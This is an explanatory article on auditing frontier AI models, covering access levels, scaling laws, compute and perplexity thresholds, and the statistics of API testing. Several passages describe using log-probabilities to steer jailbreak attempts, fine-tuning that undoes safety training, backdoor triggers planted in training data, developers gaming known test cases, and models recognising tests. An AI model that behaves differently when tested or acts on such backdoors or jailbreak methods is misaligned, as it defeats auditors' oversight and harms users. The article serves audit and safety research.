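# Why parameter counts and API access are not enough to audit frontier AI models, and what deeper inspection requires

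## What does an audit of an AI model check, and what can an auditor be given?

An audit of an AI model is an independent check of a claim its developer makes about it. A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon, or that staff tested it for three months before release. The auditor gathers evidence and reports whether the claim is true. How much the auditor can find out depends heavily on what the developer provides. The developer may provide only an account on its API, the interface through which customers send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs. It may also provide the model itself and records of how it built the model.

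The question matters most for frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many frontier developers do not publish their models, so outsiders see only what those developers choose to show.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input into an output. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number. Training adjusts numbers like these, which are called the model's parameters. A parameter count is how many of them the model has. The full set, stored as a file, is called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

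Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Developers charge by the token. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that both models would cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. To produce each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Using a finished model this way is called inference, and the intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations.

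Training comes before all this and happens in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce its mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Post-training then changes the same parameters to make the model useful. Developers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. During training they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. A company therefore usually has several versions of what it calls "the model".

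Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see only a summary of it.

### What the customer actually uses

The weights are one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the product's properties and risks, describes GPT-5 itself as a system. The name covered four models: a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a mini version of each that took over when a customer reached a usage limit. A router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model.

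Besides routing, a deployed system usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text. It may have tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. It has filters, often separate AI models called classifiers, that inspect inputs and outputs. It also has a limit on how much reasoning it can do. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, because a single score would not have shown how much the result depended on that effort.

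Two products can share the same weights but have different filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, named differently by Anthropic because their safeguards differ. At launch, when Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those are the sessions an auditor of dangerous capabilities would care about.

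The arrangement has since become more complex. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the newer Fable 5.2, lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity requests. In the Claude apps, the switch is automatic by default, and a label tells the user which model replied. API customers have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops. The same question can therefore get an answer in the app but not through the API, even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI has used a similar design. Its developer page *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that route high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2.

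A test result applies to the configuration that was tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for audit findings going out of date because the company has changed a filter threshold, a tool or a routing rule without changing the weights. Developers also choose different configurations for different tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) ran on the main model without the classifiers that protect it in production. The tests of protections for teenagers ran with those protections switched on. Both choices are sensible, since the first tests the model and the second tests something closer to the product, but a reader who confused them would draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI also misconfigured an evaluation on a set of health questions, and revised the figures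 nineteen days after publishing the card.

### Five kinds of claim

Other industries have long audited manufacturers' claims. American carmakers, for example, must publish fuel economy figures, which they verify themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit (Cen and Alur, 2024). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the paper that gives this example, also distinguishes auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor works for the organisation, an external auditor is an outsider under contract to it, and a third-party auditor, who may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit, has no such contract. In what follows, an auditor is anyone from outside the company.

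Claims about AI models differ in what it takes to check them. Tarn, an invented company, sells a model called Heron through an API and makes the five statements below.

| Kind of claim | What Tarn states | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: which model this is | The API serves Heron, the 400-billion-parameter model that Tarn tested in March | Tarn now serves a smaller or later version |
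| Capability: what it can do | Heron cannot write working attack code against well-defended software | Tarn's testers gave Heron too few tools or too little time to reason |
| Behaviour: how it tends to act | Heron does not bend its answers to suit a user's politics | It does so in kinds of conversation that nobody tried |
| Safeguards: whether the protections work | Tarn's filters stop requests for help with biological weapons | A user who splits the request into harmless-looking steps gets through |
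| Company practice: whether the firm does what it says | Tarn removed hazardous biology papers from the training data and reviews every release | The clean-up missed a source, or one release skipped the review |

The different kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Capability is the most Heron can do when someone tries hard to draw it out, while behaviour is what it does in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues note that a model with worrying abilities may still be low-risk behind strong controls, so a bad result on capability does not by itself refute a claim that the product is safe. Identity matters to both capability and behaviour, because the findings on them may not carry over if the auditor examined a different model from the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues found that, up to December 2025, outside assessors looked mainly at capability and increasingly at behaviour, and paid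 comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk.

### Four levels of access

The usual terms for what an auditor receives come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They took black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added a fourth term, outside-the-box.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a test set, a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. An auditor could give Heron two hundred pieces of well-defended software and ask it to break into each. One success would refute Tarn's capability claim, while two hundred failures would support the claim without proving it, because the auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and some other wording might have worked. The auditor could also try to get Heron to help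 with a biological weapon. If Heron declined, the auditor might not know whether the model had refused or a filter had blocked the request, since black-box access, as Casper and colleagues observe, does not let anyone study the parts separately. The auditor would have only indirect evidence about the model's identity and none about Tarn's release reviews.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, most commonly the probabilities of possible next tokens, which APIs report as logarithms (log-probabilities, or logprobs). An auditor can use these to guide an attack. Suppose Heron refuses a request, and the auditor alters the wording slightly, which raises the chance that the reply opens with "Sure" from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A black-box auditor would almost certainly see another refusal, with no sign that the change had helped. A grey-box auditor sees the log-probability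 rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, keeps the change and tries another. This feedback lets the auditor test Tarn's safeguards harder with the same number of queries.

White-box access covers the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a given number inside the calculation changed slightly. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, for example by training Heron briefly on a few examples of attack code and then repeating the two hundred tasks. Developers try to train dangerous abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures. If a little training made Heron succeed, the ability had probably been there all along, and Tarn's claim that Heron "cannot" write such code would look much weaker. To test the claim about politics,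 Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from a model's internal representations if the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence of even-handedness than any number of sample conversations. To check the model's identity, an auditor who holds the file can count its parameters, but that confirms only the size of the file, not whether Tarn's API runs it. A developer can provide white-box access while keeping the weights on its own servers by letting auditors run their analyses remotely.

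Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. With it, the auditor could search Heron's training data for the hazardous papers that Tarn says it removed. The auditor could also use Tarn's logs and question its staff to find out whether every release went through review, which can't be determined from the weights.

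Of the four levels of access, black-, grey- and white-box build on each other, but outside-the-box is separate. An auditor with all of Tarn's paperwork could not run even the simplest test set without a way to query Heron, and would learn little about how Tarn behaves from the weights alone. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, may get some of both kinds of access.

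Researchers also define "white-box access" differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in it, whereas Casper and colleagues class training data as "outside-the-box" access. An audit report that uses the term should therefore list what the auditor received.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. They reason that training data, training procedures and architecture are each compatible with many different finished models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and other ways, so only access to the trained model provides evidence about that particular model. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component. A crash test is easy to standardise and reveals few trade secrets. Cen and Alur acknowledge that it cannot show what the engineers intended, and that some audits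 need more than black-box access.

### Two shortcuts

Suppose now that Tarn offers an auditor two things, the figure of 400 billion parameters and an API key. Each invites a shortcut.

One option is to accept the declared size as a measure of what Heron can do. This is free and allows a quick comparison with other models. But size describes the architecture, and Cen and Alur warn that models with identical architectures can behave very differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone.

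The other shortcut is to test Heron through the API and trust the answers. This gives much stronger evidence, because it comes from a running system. Cen and Alur describe the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but for Heron that would hold only if the API served auditors the same configuration as customers and Heron behaved the same way under test as in use. Auditors can't safely assume either. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that knows the test cases can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

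## What does a parameter count say about what a model can do?

In 2020, Tarn's figure of 400 billion parameters would have given an auditor a fair idea of Heron's abilities. It gives a much poorer one now. Size still matters when everything else is equal, but models now rarely differ in size alone, because developers have since found many other ways to improve them.

### When size tracked capability

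OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects on which guessing would score 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Most people assumed it was larger than GPT-3, but OpenAI had stopped publishing the sizes of its main models by then.

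In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published "scaling laws" for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, training data and computation grew. The laws implied that developers with ten times the computation should make a model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers accordingly built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

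### Gopher and Chinchilla

The rule turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by having finite data, and it shrinks as D grows. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

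Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. To test the formula, the team spent about the same amount of computation on a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both into the formula gives:

| Model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
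| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss slightly, but its larger training set lowers it by much more. The small predicted gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher accompanied a large difference in ability. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%.

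The constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the exponents too coarsely. With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, so Chinchilla is still predicted to do better, but the gap is half as wide. The correction matters more for a stronger claim one might draw from the original fit, that even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only match Chinchilla. The corrected constants predict that such a model would do slightly better.

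The formula needs both a parameter count and a number of training tokens, and Tarn has given the auditor only the first. For Heron's declared 400 billion parameters, the original constants predict a loss of 1.99 if the model was trained on 300 billion tokens and 1.84 if it was trained on 8 trillion. That difference is more than twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

The auditor also cannot assume that Tarn followed the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which came out of Hoffmann and colleagues' work. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that will answer billions of queries also cares about the cost of each answer, so it may train a small model for far longer than the rule suggests. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model (2024), with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion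 tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### What else changes at a fixed size

The formula describes the pre-training of a conventional model, in which every parameter takes part in producing every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead, in which some layers consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, while the number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) is a conventional model and uses all 405 billion parameters for each token. Its Llama 4 Maverick (2025) has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Either could fairly be described as having 400 billion parameters, so an auditor who receives only Heron's parameter count can't tell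 which kind of model it is.

Developers can also transfer ability from a large model to a small one through distillation, training the small model on the large one's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, almost certainly a far larger model, solved 9.3%. Among models trained in nearly the same way, larger ones usually do better, though the gains shrink as size increases. DeepSeek trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from related model families on the same examples, and they solved 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% of the problems.

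The choice of training data matters as well as the amount. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on different sets of worked solutions. It scored 36.7% on the AIME, a thirty-question math exam, after training on 1,000 solutions picked at random from a pool of 59,000, and 50.0% after training on 1,000 selected for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the entire pool raised the score only slightly further, to 53.3%. The exact scores are not very reliable, since the gap between the two sets of 1,000 is only four questions.

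Reinforcement learning produces larger jumps. DeepSeek took a pre-trained model and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0% without adding parameters. Similar gains now appear across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

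A reasoning model can also do better by working for longer. In the *s1* experiments, researchers appended the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning whenever it tried to finish early, which made it continue. This raised its score from 50% to 57% without changing its weights. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines how quickly the computation needed for such gains grows. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it plotted accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the last, even though the line looks like steady progress.

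Tools can improve performance further. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning model o3 scored 88.9% on that year's AIME without tools and 98.4% when it could write and run Python code. The best models of late 2026 have surpassed these scores, but most of the experiments described here are still useful because they hold model size fixed while changing something else.

Tarn could therefore ship two versions of Heron with the same parameter count and very different abilities. It could also halve the count without losing any ability a customer would notice. Whether an outsider can confirm the declared size is a separate problem that matters only if the figure is useful.

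### The falling cost of a fixed score

Together, these improvements have lowered prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise work at Epoch AI that tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, a version of o3 could answer questions from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, with 75% accuracy for about 30 cents each. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

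Some of that fall has causes other than smaller or more efficient models. Chips improve, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Prices for a given level fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The size of the trend also depends on how it is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted it for model quality, and found a decline of 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data changed the estimate by 0.49 log points. The buyer's cost per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

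The two results can both be true. Matching last year's score now costs much less, but customers who move to newer models spend the savings on more reasoning. The first result is the one that matters for judging a model by its size. If a particular dangerous ability required a very large model in 2024, a much cheaper one may have it in 2026, so a list of models big enough to worry about would need constant revision.

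### Counting computation instead

Legislators have mostly used training compute instead of parameter count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, commonly approximated as 6ND, or six operations for each of the model's N parameters on each of the D tokens it is trained on. It therefore reflects the amount of training data, which a parameter count leaves out. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but the two models used about the same amount of training compute.

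The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Heron is a conventional model, it would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the Californian one after about 42 trillion. The European Commission can also designate a model below the European threshold as posing systemic risk, and the number of parameters is one of the criteria it uses.

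Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and has practical advantages that few other measures share. A developer can estimate it before training begins, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders can partly check it because large training runs need a lot of hardware. They recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger. They advise against using it alone to decide what safety measures a developer must take.

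Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon select the wrong models. Her examples of small models that beat much larger predecessors include Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before. By the 6ND approximation, Llama 3 8B also needed about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, so ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order, as ranking them by parameters would. Hooker also objects that the thresholds don't account for improvements after training, when longer reasoning or better tools may make a model much more capable.

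Later models support her argument. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Since only the active parameters are used in computing each token, 6ND gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of the European threshold, though K2 was then one of the strongest models anyone could download. The 6ND figure for a distilled model also leaves out the computation used to train its teacher.

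Still, the criticism weakens the case for a fixed threshold more than the case for a filter. A regulator with hundreds of models to consider and time to examine only ten needs some way to choose, and compute is a better starting point than size. But an auditor already examining Heron would learn little from the fact that its training exceeded 10^25 operations, since the figure can't show which abilities the training produced.

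### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the outcome of training rather than its inputs. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity is another way to express the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. To measure it, a tester gives the model a text that it did not see in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the loss, also called the log-perplexity. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value means the model predicted the text better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same as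 if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

A system that predicts text well can also compress it well, and Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from learning to do this. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing what the model learned. OpenAI supported this view with data that companies rarely release, publishing the log-perplexity of thirteen of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private text from its codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

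Pachocki calls on developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki also predicts that as perplexity falls, today's main methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this general kind, with safeguards required before each step up.

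Unlike size and compute, perplexity captures better data and training methods as well as bigger models, so a developer can't avoid a limit based on it by training more efficiently. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity may also give warning of sudden changes that a parameter count would not reveal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

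Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, whose scaling laws had encouraged the race to build bigger models, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

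One is that pre-training loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

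GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but is the weaker model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's data also support Kaplan on this point. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between them.

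Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number without making its model any less capable. The number depends on the mix of training data and the format of the test, and a company close to a limit could adjust either. The third objection is that labs barred from improving pre-training beyond a certain point will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from a follow-up post by Anthropic that labs waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

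Perplexity also has a more basic weakness, which is that it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each face ten choices between two words. The first gives the right word a probability of 60% nine times and 40% once, so its top choice is right nine times. The second gives the right word 95% eight times and 40% twice, so its top choice is right eight times. The first model's log-perplexity is 0.55 and the second's is 0.22. Lower is better, so the less accurate model scores far better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that such reversals can happen in general, although they are less likely to matter over a long and varied text than in a contrived example.

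Kaplan's first objection is the strongest, but Pachocki's wording partly allows for it, since the limits would also rest on "other measurements". Kaplan would likewise combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree about whether loss should be central to an agreement. Pre-training has been improving quickly again since early 2026, which makes the case for watching loss stronger than it would have been a year earlier.

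### Checking a perplexity figure

Suppose Tarn joins such an agreement and declares that Heron's log-perplexity is 0.74. An outsider could not verify this through the product, because the figure describes the model after pre-training and customers receive the final version. The auditor would need the pre-trained checkpoint, or at least an interface that returns the probability this checkpoint assigns to every token of a text the auditor supplies. Log-probabilities for the model's own replies would not be enough.

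The auditor would also need to control the test text. OpenAI tested on private code, which makes it less likely that the answers were in the training data but also prevents outsiders from examining the test. Results on a different text would not be comparable with Tarn's declared figure, and if the auditor published that text, Tarn could train on it. A sensible compromise would be to keep a text secret and test every developer's checkpoint on it. Even then, someone would have to search the training data for copies. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of this problem in their comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include parts of the test.

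Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models assign a word the same probability, and one splits it into two tokens while the other splits it into four, the second will have half the loss per token. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they compared Chinchilla with other models. An auditor can do this with the raw probabilities and the tokenizer (the software that splits the text), but not with the published figure alone. According to oaoage, each lab currently measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

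Finally, the auditor would have to establish that the checkpoint Tarn provided was the ancestor of the Heron that customers use, which requires training records or someone inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announces a plan that could supply such a person. Embedded evaluators from several outside organisations would monitor key metrics, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. The listed metrics are the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. They do not include pre-training loss, but an evaluator with that much access would be well placed to check it.

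## What can honest testing through an API establish, and what does it miss?

Suppose Tarn is honest and gives the auditor the same version of Heron that its customers use, and Heron behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. The auditor can't rely on either assumption, but making both shows the most that API testing can establish.

### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur list practical advantages of black-box audits besides giving evidence about the finished model and protecting trade secrets. The auditor chooses the inputs, so they can test Heron before its release and in situations that have not arisen yet. The same test works on any architecture, so if Tarn rebuilds Heron as a mixture-of-experts model, the auditor can give it the same two hundred hacking tasks and compare the scores. The auditor also needs little knowledge of how Heron works.

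AI systems suit this kind of test better than people do. Cen and Alur write that an auditor of a company that hires without AI would have to gather everyone involved and ask them to judge applications as they normally would. This would be slow, and the staff could hide their real preferences while the auditor watched. An AI screening tool can assess thousands of applications overnight, and the auditor can then change one detail in each and run them all again.

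Outsiders have found serious faults with very little access. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers and journalists typically audit without much access to data or models, and that researchers have found harmful biases in systems such as face recognition services. The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial products identified gender in photographs of 1,270 people. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

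An outside test is also easy to repeat. In 2024 the non-profit AlgorithmWatch wrote 817 prompts about three German state elections and put them to Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and two OpenAI models. It told the companies what it had found about the two elections held on 1 September, then checked whether the answers changed for the third, held three weeks later. Only Microsoft's answers changed.

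### One failure and ten thousand passes

One piece of working attack code from Heron would refute Tarn's capability claim. Someone else could easily confirm the finding by running the code, without knowing how Heron works internally.

Findings about averages are less certain, because they can arise by chance. Cen and Alur warn about testing for many things at once. An auditor who checks twenty unrelated properties, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if Heron is faultless.

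A clean result proves much less than a failure does. Cen and Alur explain this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules ask for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant". But statistical significance measures evidence against the starting presumption, so if the auditor presumes that a fair tool is fair, no amount of data will produce a significant confirmation.

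The choice of presumption also affects how much data companies hand over. If the auditor presumes that a company is compliant, the company has a reason to supply as little as possible. Reversing the presumption would give it a reason to supply more.

How much a clean result does prove depends on the number of tests. Suppose Heron gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of all queries. The chance that one random query goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent queries all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the auditor sets that chance at 5%:

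(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 random queries without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that Heron fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. That still allows about 300 failures per million uses, and a popular product can reach a million uses in a morning.

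Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean queries. At Claude Fable 5's launch prices, a 1,000-token query with a 1,000-token reply costs six cents, so the auditor's bill would rise from $600 to $180,000. Someone would also have to grade 3 million answers, almost certainly with another AI model. If the grading missed half of the dangerous answers, the limit would double.

Tarn can prove a modest claim, such as that Heron fails less than once in 1,000 queries. The auditor presumes the opposite and rejects that presumption if about 3,000 random queries produce no failures. No number of queries could prove that Heron never fails. As Casper and colleagues put it, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

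### Whose questions?

The rule of three works only if the auditor draws test queries from the same population as real ones. Tarn knows what its customers ask, but an outsider usually has to guess. Cen and Alur argue more generally that an auditor needs some model of where the inputs come from, and that the audit's error rates are meaningless without one. For a hiring tool, the employer's past applications can provide that model, while the equivalent for a chatbot is a sample of private conversations.

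A random sample of real conversations can contain too few relevant cases to reveal rare failures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% included a request that broke the company's election rules. If an auditor could draw 10,000 of those conversations at random, about 51 would be about elections. Even if Claude failed in none of those 51, its failure rate on election questions could still be almost 6%. There would also be an 82% chance that the sample contained no rule-breaking requests, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about how Claude handles them.

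An auditor can get around this by writing thousands of questions, all about elections. The measured failure rate will apply only to the kinds of questions the auditor thought of. If real voters write longer messages, make more spelling mistakes or mention their own circumstances, the model may fail at a different rate for them.

Rare triggers are a harder problem. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Even if Tarn is honest, Heron could have one if somebody planted the right text on web pages used to train it. Ten thousand ordinary questions would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the auditor would correctly report a low failure rate for ordinary use. But the person who planted the backdoor could trigger it every time. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, because an attacker who has found one that works will keep using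 it. The failure rate over typical queries is therefore the wrong measure for Tarn's claim about biological weapons.

So auditors also search for failures deliberately. They may choose each query based on earlier answers, which Cen and Alur expect to expose more faults for the same effort. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts that people wrote or helped to write, and anyone with an API account can try those. But the rule of three does not apply to a deliberate search, because the queries are not random. If a skilled team spends a month on Heron and finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts the team. Some successful attacks also look like gibberish, which people would be very unlikely to write by hand.

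### Reasons behind the answers

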